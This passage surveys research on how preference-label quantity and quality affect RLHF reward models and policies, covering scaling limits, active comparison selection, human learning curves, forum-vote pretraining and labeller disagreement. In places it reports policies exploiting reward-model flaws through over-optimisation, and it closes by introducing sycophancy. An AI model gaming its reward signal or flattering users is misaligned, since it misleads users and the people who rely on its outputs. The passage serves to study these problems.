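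The number of comparisons limits the reward a policy can reach, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about other responses, so picking an unlabelled one earns an average reward. If a fraction p of the labelled responses is relevant to a new prompt, the policy has about 2pM useful responses to choose from. Even if the labels revealed the exact rewards of these responses, the policy could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N independent normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

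Growth is slow because excellent responses are rare. About one response in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, one in 32,000 is more than four, and one in 3.5 million is more than five. The table shows the data limit for a hypothetical p of 1%.

| Comparisons (M) | Highest useful KL budget | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
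| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 600,000 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| 6,000,000 | 11.7 | 4.8 |

The middle column shows the value of K at which the two limits are equal. With 600 comparisons, this value is about the KL divergence from choosing the best of 34 responses. Optimising beyond this value cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

The MIT researchers also prove that a policy can come close to the limit. Their method takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, so 500,000 comparisons cover about 1,000 responses. Error-free labels then give a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant response. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

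With Bradley-Terry labels, the method ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. The loss from ranking errors shrinks towards zero as M grows, so random label error delays the gain but does not change how fast it eventually grows.

This result is compatible with the theorem in which quadrupling the labels halves the error. That theorem concerns the shortfall from a fixed best policy whose features the comparisons cover. The MIT theory has no fixed target, because a larger set of responses nearly always contains a better one. The MIT theory describes the search for outstanding responses better than the task of reliably avoiding unacceptable ones.

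The theorem's assumption that rewards are independent is also strong. A real reward model can learn from some responses that fabricated quotations are bad and apply this to responses it has never seen. In the theory, a label gives information only about responses connected to the labelled pair through comparisons, and only p accounts for what carries over to new prompts. The theorem therefore suggests a formula to test on language models but does not prove that they follow it.

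### Testing the formula on language models

The MIT experiments used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the simulated labeller. It compared responses that a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had written to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. Each prompt had 300 pairs of responses, and no response appeared in more than one pair. The researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

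The researchers tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The reward model selected the best of N responses for values of N up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest true reward across those values. They also tried *exponential tilting*, which reweights the responses as the exact solution to KL-penalised training would.

They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M), where a and b are constants and f is one of four functions. The table below shows the results for the smallest reward model, with error-free labels and best-of-N. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. The last column, calculated from the four functions themselves, gives the share of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that each function predicts by 13,400 comparisons.

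| Function of M | R² | Predicted share of the rise by 13,400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 54% |
| log M | 0.990 | 50% |
| √M | 0.803 | 17% |
| M | 0.571 | 4% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The curves for √(log M) and log M are almost the same over this range, and the difference in fit was not statistically significant for this reward model. For the 1.7-billion and 4-billion models with error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

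In the noisy condition, where Bradley-Terry choices changed 33.6% of the labels, R² for √(log M) fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest reward model. Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on pairs with nearly equal rewards, so they do less damage than flipping the same share of labels regardless of the reward gap would.

If gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%:

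√(log 300,000 / log 600) ≈ 1.40

Increasing the gain by 40% takes 500 times as many labels, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. The fitted curves include the constant a, so the proportional increase in the experiments may not be exactly 40%, but the returns diminish just as steadily.

The experiment's design limits how far this result generalises. The researchers added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the curve combines the effect of more labels with that of more varied ones. They chose the best N using the simulated labeller's scores, whereas a developer would have to guess when to stop. They also trained only reward models, not the policy.

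The curve fit well even though the distribution of true reward was skewed, rather than normal, for each of four prompts the researchers examined. It also fit well from 600 comparisons upwards, with little sign of the threshold near 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. These newer reward models started from much stronger language models, which may be why they needed fewer labels to begin learning.

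### Choosing comparisons during training

The MIT experiments used pairs fixed in advance, all from one unchanging policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked how much labelling a developer could save by updating the policy continually and choosing which pairs to label. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight language model.

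The simulated labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. It drew each choice at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were somewhat inconsistent. The team had 200,000 training prompts and collected one comparison for each prompt it used. On 1,000 separate prompts, it measured the *win rate*, the average probability that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

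The baseline was *offline* training. The starting policy wrote all the responses, the simulated labeller compared them, and the team trained a reward model and then a policy. The new method differed in three ways.

**Online updating.** The team updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so later labels compared responses from a better policy. Gao and colleagues had predicted that fresh labels would help. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that training in k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises true reward by fall × d × log k.

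Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a small positive number to every response's training signal. In the basic update, the signal is the predicted probability that the response beats the other one, minus one half. If the better response has an 80% predicted chance of winning, its signal is +0.3 and the other's is −0.3. Adding 0.05, a value made up for this example, would change the signals to +0.35 and −0.25, so training would raise the probability of good responses slightly more strongly than it lowered that of bad ones. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also prevented the collapse, but led to lower win rates.

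To choose the most informative pair for labelling, the team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random values and producing its own reward estimates. The networks' predictions differ more on questions that past labels have not settled. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 pairs, and the team sent the labeller the pair on which the 100 predicted probabilities varied most.

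The method selects pairs for which some networks confidently predict one winner and others predict the opposite. This differs from choosing pairs that look like near-ties, because if all 100 networks predict a 50% chance for each response, the variance is zero and the method skips the pair.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The method's least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would reveal almost nothing. Its most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

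With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000. Online updating accounted for part of the gain, and choosing informative pairs raised the win rate further. The team tuned all the methods by trial and error and did not publish enough detail for others to reproduce them. The same simulated labeller supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so a model that had only learned the labeller's quirks would appear to have improved.

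### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels with their method would match one billion with offline training. This figure comes from fitting the following curve to each method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve approaches a win rate of 100%, which corresponds to an error floor of zero in the usual learning curve.

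A floor of zero is unlikely even with a perfect labeller. On some prompts, the starting policy already gives the best possible answer, such as "Positive", so no policy can win more than half the time on those prompts. If this were true of one prompt in five, the highest possible win rate would be 90%.

The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at one million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If b were 1.5 times as large, the saving would grow from tenfold to about 70-fold over the same range. The thousandfold saving, unlike the measured tenfold one, therefore depends heavily on the shape of both curves far beyond the data.

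### Results from other ways of choosing comparisons

Several other teams have needed fewer labels by choosing which comparisons to label. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had earlier reached high performance with far fewer queries by using uncertainty to select them, though they updated only the reward model. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use uncertainty to select prompts for labelling. When an ensemble of reward models disagrees about which response is best, their method sends the prompt and responses to the labeller. Otherwise, it uses the ensemble's own choice. With the same number of queries, up to 30,000, it achieved higher win rates than three other online methods on two small language models. The ensemble's own labels train only the policy, because training the ensemble on them would reinforce its mistakes.

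Gains can also be small. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reward a policy for producing comparisons unlike those already collected. After three rounds, the policy's win rate on prompts similar to the training ones was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary online DPO.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection of preference pairs with random selection in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters, and found almost no benefit. Active selection did not consistently raise win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, in harmlessness training. With one of the reward models as labeller, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, because some training runs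 collapsed, while active selection did not lower them.

The selection rule may explain why this result differs from Asghari and colleagues' result. Oh and colleagues used no ensemble. They picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward. If that implied reward is accurate, such pairs have obvious winners, so labelling them provides little information. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this one popular rule than against choosing by ensemble disagreement. It also shows that random pairs from an up-to-date policy are a strong baseline.

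The selection rule also matters in theory. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider three responses, one of which is the best. A method that favours responses with uncertain rewards can keep comparing the other two with each other when it needs to compare one of them with the best. They prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to β, the strength of the KL penalty. At a ratio of 10, this is about 11,000 rounds. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, similarly argue that classical rules for designing experiments suit preference learning poorly, and report savings from rules made for comparisons.

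### How slow growth and large savings can both be true

The proof of the square-root-logarithmic limit assumes that the pairs are chosen without any information about the rewards. Asghari and colleagues chose each pair using everything learned from earlier labels, so the limit does not apply to their method and does not rule out a tenfold or even a thousandfold saving.

Using earlier results to decide which pairs to compare next can cut the number of comparisons needed to find the best of 1,000 responses by a factor of 500. Comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons. If labels are error-free, a knockout tournament takes only 999, because each comparison eliminates one response and only winners advance to the next round.

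Slow growth also makes large savings in labels easier to achieve, because a fairly modest improvement in the policy can equal the effect of many times more labels. If gain is proportional to √(log M), one billion labels produce only about 22% more gain than one million, so a method that got 22% more gain from a million labels would match the ordinary method with a billion. By the same calculation, a method would need about 11% more gain at 20,000 labels to match the ordinary method with 200,000.

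These percentages illustrate the relationship, but they cannot be used to convert one study's results into the other's because the studies measured different outcomes. The MIT researchers measured the true reward of the best responses they could select from a fixed policy, while Asghari and colleagues measured how often a changing policy beat its starting point. That win rate cannot exceed 100%, but the gain in the MIT theory has no upper limit. If the square-root-logarithmic law carries over to policy training, it is more likely to describe the offline baseline than the online method.

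Using the online method with human labellers would raise practical problems that a simulated labeller avoids. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means more than 300 updates, and training must wait for the labellers each time. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) partly addresses this delay for general decision problems, with an algorithm that selects a whole batch of informative comparisons at once so that many people can label them in parallel. Larger batches save time, but the later comparisons in each batch must be chosen without the answers to the earlier ones. The pairs that a reward model finds most informative may also be harder for people to judge, and a higher error rate on those pairs would offset some of the benefit of choosing them.

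## Learning curves measured on people's own preferences

When the labels come from people instead of a model, each additional comparison still helps less than the one before. Researchers have measured this mainly through the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons. Few have measured how additional labels affect the trained policy, because each measurement is expensive.

### One percentage point per doubling

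*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports an early learning curve. Labellers compared two summaries of the same Reddit post, and the team trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 added about 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points, about as much as tripling the data.

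To get careful labels, the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking whether the labellers agreed with them. Labelling the training set took thousands of hours. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of these labels came close to the accuracy of a single person.

Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons:

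accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The logarithms appear to be natural, since an appendix to the same paper gives log(64) as about 4.2. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would reach 72%. Doubling D adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about one percentage point, nearly the same as for summaries. Doubling P adds only half a point.

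For the same model to reach 80%, log(D / 80,000) must equal 0.08 / 0.015, or 5.33. That takes 207 times as many comparisons, about 16.6 million. The table compares this prediction with a curve that follows the square-root rate from statistical theory. The curve is drawn here to match the formula's accuracy at 80,000 comparisons and its gain from 40,000 to 80,000.

| Comparisons | Bai and colleagues' formula | Square-root curve |
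|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| 80,000 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 320,000 | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| 1,280,000 | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| 16,600,000 | 80.0% | 74.3% |

The two curves differ by less than half a percentage point between 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Beyond that, one keeps rising and would pass 100% at about ten trillion comparisons, while the other levels off at 74.5%. Anthropic's fit used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons, which is too few to show which curve is more accurate.

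Mistakes in the test labels also limit measured accuracy. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers chose the same response in only about 63% of 320 sampled comparisons. If both groups erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 75% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would match the crowdworkers' labels only about 75% of the time. The real limit is probably higher, because the reward models also scored several points worse on this sample than on the full test set. Still, reward models might not reach 80% accuracy with any number of training labels.

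The fit was less regular on other data. Anthropic had also collected *red-teaming* comparisons, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful of the two. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, so the two kinds of label conflict when mixed. Accuracy on the mixture still rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, but less smoothly. On OpenAI's summaries, the curves changed shape abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest this might be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

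### Why the gain differs between datasets

The gain per doubling varies with the dataset and the model, so one point is not a general rule. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing samples of four public datasets. The average gain per doubling was highest on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, at 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones, probably because larger models have already learned more of what the labels teach before training on them.

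Those gains were all measured on test comparisons from the same dataset as the training comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests chat, reasoning and safety, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Ten thousand comparisons from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset, which suggests that a team with a specialised target should consider how closely its labels match that target before how many it has.

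Larger collections of human labels have continued to improve accuracy on their own test sets. Meta's researchers retrained their reward models as each week's labels arrived, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that accuracy had not levelled off by the end. Shen, Sharma and Qin give the collection's size as 2.9 million comparisons.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a newer curve that flattens much sooner. The model was OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, tested on human labels for helpfulness, harmlessness and a mixture of the two. Average accuracy rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the training data to 65.6% with four tenths, or 2.6 points per doubling, then slipped to 64.9% with half. A model this small may have run out of capacity, in which case the flattening is weak evidence about the labels.

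### Fifteen million forum votes

Nobody has paid for enough comparisons to extend these curves by another factor of ten or a hundred. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, used votes from online forums instead. It took pairs of answers to the same question and treated the one with more net upvotes as preferred. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, pairs from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, produced the best reward models. Pairs from its mathematics site alone did about as well on tests of general preferences.

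The team then collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once. They measured the standard reward-model loss on test sets from other sources.

| What the test asks for | Examples | Effect of more pairs on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers | Fluent answers that are off topic, incomplete or contain planted errors | Fell as a power law at every model size |
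| Picking the correct answer | Mathematics, code, science questions | Fell consistently for the 72-billion model; mixed for 7 billion; no useful learning for 1.5 billion |
| Matching subjective preferences | Choices by website users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose, at every size |

Under a power law, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the loss, so the loss on flawed answers had not reached a visible floor even at 15 million pairs. Wang and colleagues infer that reward models score polished but wrong answers too highly partly because they were trained on too little data. More pairs could therefore also reduce over-optimisation.

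On questions with correct answers, model size limited how much training on the votes helped. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on simple programming and following instructions, but got worse on harder code and graduate-level science. All three models were trained on the same votes, but only the largest improved in every area.

### How far style explains the flat curve

Wang and colleagues suspected that scores on the subjective tests looked flat because the people and models that labelled the tests tended to choose long, heavily formatted answers, while the reward model was learning to score answers regardless of length or formatting.

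There is good evidence that the model learned to favour longer answers almost at once and used most of the remaining millions of pairs to learn the exceptions. On held-out forum pairs where voters had favoured the longer answer, its accuracy was 82% very early in training and stayed about there. Where voters had favoured the shorter answer, its accuracy began at 57% and improved with the logarithm of the amount of training data.

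To test whether a taste for style caused the disagreement, the team fitted a simple formula to the labels in each subjective test set. It predicted each choice from the reward model's score gap and from differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. If it did, adding the four style terms should lower the loss, and lower it more as the reward model grew less sensitive to style.

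This happened with labels from GPT-4 and from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. After controlling for style, the 72-billion-parameter model also beat the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. But the curves still didn't improve with more training pairs. On HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed written guidelines, the style terms made almost no difference, and that curve was flat too. Style explains why the larger model looked no better than the smaller one, but not why more data didn't help. Wang and colleagues did not determine the reason, but they suspect that forum voters and the test labellers differ in other ways.

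Another experiment supports the claim about style. The team had each reward model choose the best of 256 responses and scored the choices on two benchmarks that use an AI model as judge. The chosen responses became shorter as the reward models trained on more pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value conciseness, scores improved until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where it is not, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

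### What the votes added to 7,000 human comparisons

Forum votes are cheap, so a developer could train on them first and on expensive labels afterward. Wang and colleagues tried this, with about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 as the expensive labels. The table gives the style-adjusted accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model, and results for two larger datasets used without the votes.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | Votes, then 7,000 | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
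|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' preferences | 64.8% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| Mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| Python programming | 70.5% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
| Fluent but wrong or off-topic answers | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.3% | 69.6% | 60.5% |

Training on the votes first added 7 or 8 points on tests where answers are clearly right or wrong, and about 2 points on users' preferences. On all five tests, training on the votes and then on 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons beat training on 100,000 comparisons without the votes. But the 100,000 comparisons come from UltraFeedback, whose labels were written by a model, so the datasets differ in more than size and the table doesn't show how many HelpSteer2 labels the votes replaced.

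The benefit of training on the forum votes first shrank as human data grew. With the 800,000 comparisons, it was 0.8 points of accuracy on users' preferences and 0.1 on Python programming. Accuracy on users' preferences still reached 68.9%, compared with 66.7% after the smaller dataset, so it had not reached its ceiling. Comparisons closer to the test's subject improved it after millions of forum votes had stopped helping.

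The bottom row is a concern for safety work because the largest dataset gave by far the worst result on harmlessness, and adding the votes did not improve it (60.0% with them). Neither 15 million votes nor 800,000 general comparisons made up for the lack of labels about harmlessness itself.

### What more data does for the policy

The first batch of human comparisons can improve a policy a great deal. In OpenAI's summarisation work, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy was trained on human comparisons, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human-written summaries. Later studies have mostly tested whether policies keep improving with more data, which usually means more prompts for policy training and no new human labels.

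Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, collected more than 200,000 such prompts for a 9-billion-parameter policy. The reward model's score rose steadily throughout training. Results on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely changed.

A larger reward model helped modestly. Training raised the policy's average score on five benchmarks from 50.7% to 52.3% with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AlignBench, which tests general chat, the policy did better with the smaller reward model, and Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had fitted the noise in its preference labels. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

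Part of the shortfall arose in policy training. Scores rose considerably more when the team used the reward model only to pick the best of several responses than when they trained the policy on the same number of responses per prompt. The reward model could evidently identify good answers that the policy did not learn to produce.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reached the same limit with far more prompts. Working at ByteDance, they added five million new prompts to an existing million. The smaller of their two models scored 37.7 overall both with the original prompts and with all six million. Its results peaked at about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

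The team traced the problem to the reward model, which compared each new response with a reference answer and gave 0.5 when the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and had picked up phrasings that the reward model overrated. These problems were more common and more severe at higher scores.

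They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, where the policy had found less to exploit, and began training with code and mathematics. The overall score of the larger model, which has about 150 billion parameters, rose from 34.0 to 35.4 on their harder test set, and human evaluators' ratings rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% instead made the smaller model worse.

How long training kept improving results depended on what judged the answers. When a program could check the answer, for example by running the code, results improved until training ended. When a reward model could compare the answer with a known correct one, results improved until about step 2,800. When the reward model relied only on learned preferences, results improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. Selecting prompts delays the damage from a flawed reward model but adds no information about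 what people want.

Fresh human labels do add such information, and policies that receive them have kept improving for longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, annotators compared responses from recent models, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the main training signal. Seven of the eight generations released to the public raised user engagement in week-long controlled trials. The trials don't isolate the effect of the labels, because each generation changed several things at once. People can also spend more time with a chatbot without its answers getting better.

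### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

Accuracy gives every test comparison the same weight, but policy training depends on how much true reward each mistake loses. If a reward model's accuracy improves by one percentage point, it chooses correctly on ten more pairs per thousand. Those ten corrections are worth 1 unit of true reward in total if the responses in each pair differ by 0.1, and 30 units if they differ by 3. *Llama 2* accordingly stresses that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the policy.

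The same reasoning helps explain how a mediocre reward model can be useful. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that a reward model that matched human choices only about 65% of the time could still guide training. This is plausible if the model's mistakes were scattered or fell on pairs of nearly equal quality, but not if they all favoured long answers.

The sizes of the score gaps also matter, and accuracy doesn't measure them. Suppose two reward models both rank a good response above a bad one, the first by 0.6 points and the second by 0.01. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of the good response by about 400 under the first model and 1.1 under the second. Rescaling can fix scores that are too close together everywhere. It helps less when a reward model separates the responses in its test set well but gives nearly the same score to everything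 this particular policy writes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tests this by training several starting policies with several reward models. A reward model based on Gemma-2B had the scores that varied most across the policies' responses, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so true reward did not rise as much. The best reward model to train with depended on the starting policy and was not always the most accurate one.

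Accuracy is also measured on the responses in the test set, and training moves the policy's responses away from those. When Anthropic's crowdworkers compared successive versions of a policy, they saw much less improvement than the reward model's scores had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' live conversations differed from the stored ones the team had used to track the scores. In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, human ratings of the policy rose and then fell as it was optimised further against a reward model. Simulated labellers' scores followed the same pattern in later work. After heavy optimisation against an early reward model, higher scores from that model went with worse summaries.

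## How often human labellers disagree, err, or err in the same direction

Two people comparing the same pair of responses typically choose the same one 60% to 80% of the time. Some of their disagreements are random slips, which a developer can offset with more labels, but many are not errors. Labellers can also share a mistake, in which case their agreement hides it and collecting more labels from them only reinforces it.

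### Agreement in the main datasets

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports just under 80% agreement on 300 comparisons. Shen and colleagues cite 76% agreement for OpenAI's summarisation data. The table also includes two figures from 2022. Its last column shows how often each person would have to be wrong if every disagreement came from an independent mistake.

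| Comparisons | Whose choices | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chatbot data | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 25% |
| Research reports | Experts | 71.4% | 17% |
| InstructGPT | Trained labellers | 72.6% | 16% |
| OpenAI's summaries | People and the collected labels | 76% | 14% |
| *TaP* | Human annotators | Just under 80% | 11% |

The error rate implied by labellers' disagreement is too high if they disagree because their tastes differ, and too low if they tend to make the same mistakes.

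A model can match experts' labels more often than the experts match each other. In the study of research reports, the three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen expert on every unanimous pair and on two-thirds of the others, or 86% overall. The study treats the experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels, but its own model, which reached 65.7%, may have had much more room to improve than that bound suggests.

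Many papers report agreement as *kappa*, which adjusts for chance. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. With two equally common choices, 71.4% agreement is a kappa of 0.43. For graded judgements, a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each comparison, and 0.39 for the unfiltered labels of Nvidia's HelpSteer2.

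*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.89 for Nvidia's next dataset, which looks extraordinarily high beside these figures. Most of the difference could come from filtering. The team collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped any comparison on which even those three were far apart. This raises agreement even when labellers choose at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three of them always agree. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the earlier dataset, kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after similar filtering that also removed untrusted annotators. The higher figures measure agreement among the labels that remain, so they are a poor guide to how often people agree.

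### Why people disagree

Asking the same person to label a comparison again can help to separate the causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Would the person choose the same way again? | Is a label wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller clicked without reading | Often not | Yes |
| The responses are almost equally good | Often not | No, and little depends on the choice |
| The instructions do not define "better" | Usually | Only by a standard that the developer never stated |
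| The labellers want different things | Usually | No |

Zhang and colleagues read comparisons on which labellers had disagreed to find out why. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, labellers had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases in each dataset. Errors in the responses, which some labellers may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

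These percentages overlap because a case could have several causes, and they depend on researchers' inferences about other people's reasons. Three of the researchers classified the same 50 cases from each dataset, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6. The evidence is good enough to reject carelessness as the cause of most disagreement, but not to estimate its share precisely.

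People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in two datasets where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the multinational dataset, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

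Such ratings may reflect no preference at all. Others seem to depend on what a person notices. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. On pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. These figures don't translate directly into wrong preference labels, because a rating can change a lot without changing which of two responses a person prefers.

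Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends towards leniency and does not simply average out. But the scale may partly explain this link, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is unclear whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

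### Two estimates of wrong labels in Anthropic's data

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons range from about 25% to 39%, but the two numbers measure different things.

The lower figure is the implied error rate in the first table. It assumes that labellers make mistakes independently and that each comparison had a right answer. It also comes from a small sample that may have been harder than average.

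The higher figure, 38.97%, comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). Pan, Yang and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, but no person checked whether the flagged labels were wrong.

Pan and colleagues' method would probably produce a high figure even if the labels were right. It treats each response separately, as good or bad, whereas Anthropic's labellers only said which of two responses was better. If both responses are excellent, a classifier that correctly rates the rejected one as good will contradict the label, even though the labeller made no mistake.

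This effect can be large even if labellers never err. Suppose a checker ranks every response perfectly by quality and calls the better half "good". A response that is better than 80% of the others still loses one in five random pairings, and the checker then counts its label as wrong. With random pairing, the checker contradicts 25% of the labels, although all of them are correct. The share approaches 50% if the two responses in each pair are always close in quality. Shen and colleagues found that paired responses in Anthropic's data are much more alike in content than those in the model-labelled UltraFeedback.

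Pan and colleagues' estimates were 1.4%, 3.6% and 6.1% for three datasets that include ratings of single responses, compared with 39% for Anthropic's comparisons and 48% for SHP, which consists of preferences between Reddit posts. The mismatch between comparisons and single scores would produce this kind of gap, though better labelling in the first three datasets could also explain part of it.

Estimates of this kind can also miss real mistakes. If crowdworkers regularly prefer answers with dead web links, a classifier trained on their labels learns the same preference and does not flag those labels as mistakes. The 39% is therefore neither a count of human errors nor a reliable upper limit on them.

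### Agreement with the user

Labellers who all favour the same flaw will agree with one another but give wrong labels. The best-studied result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

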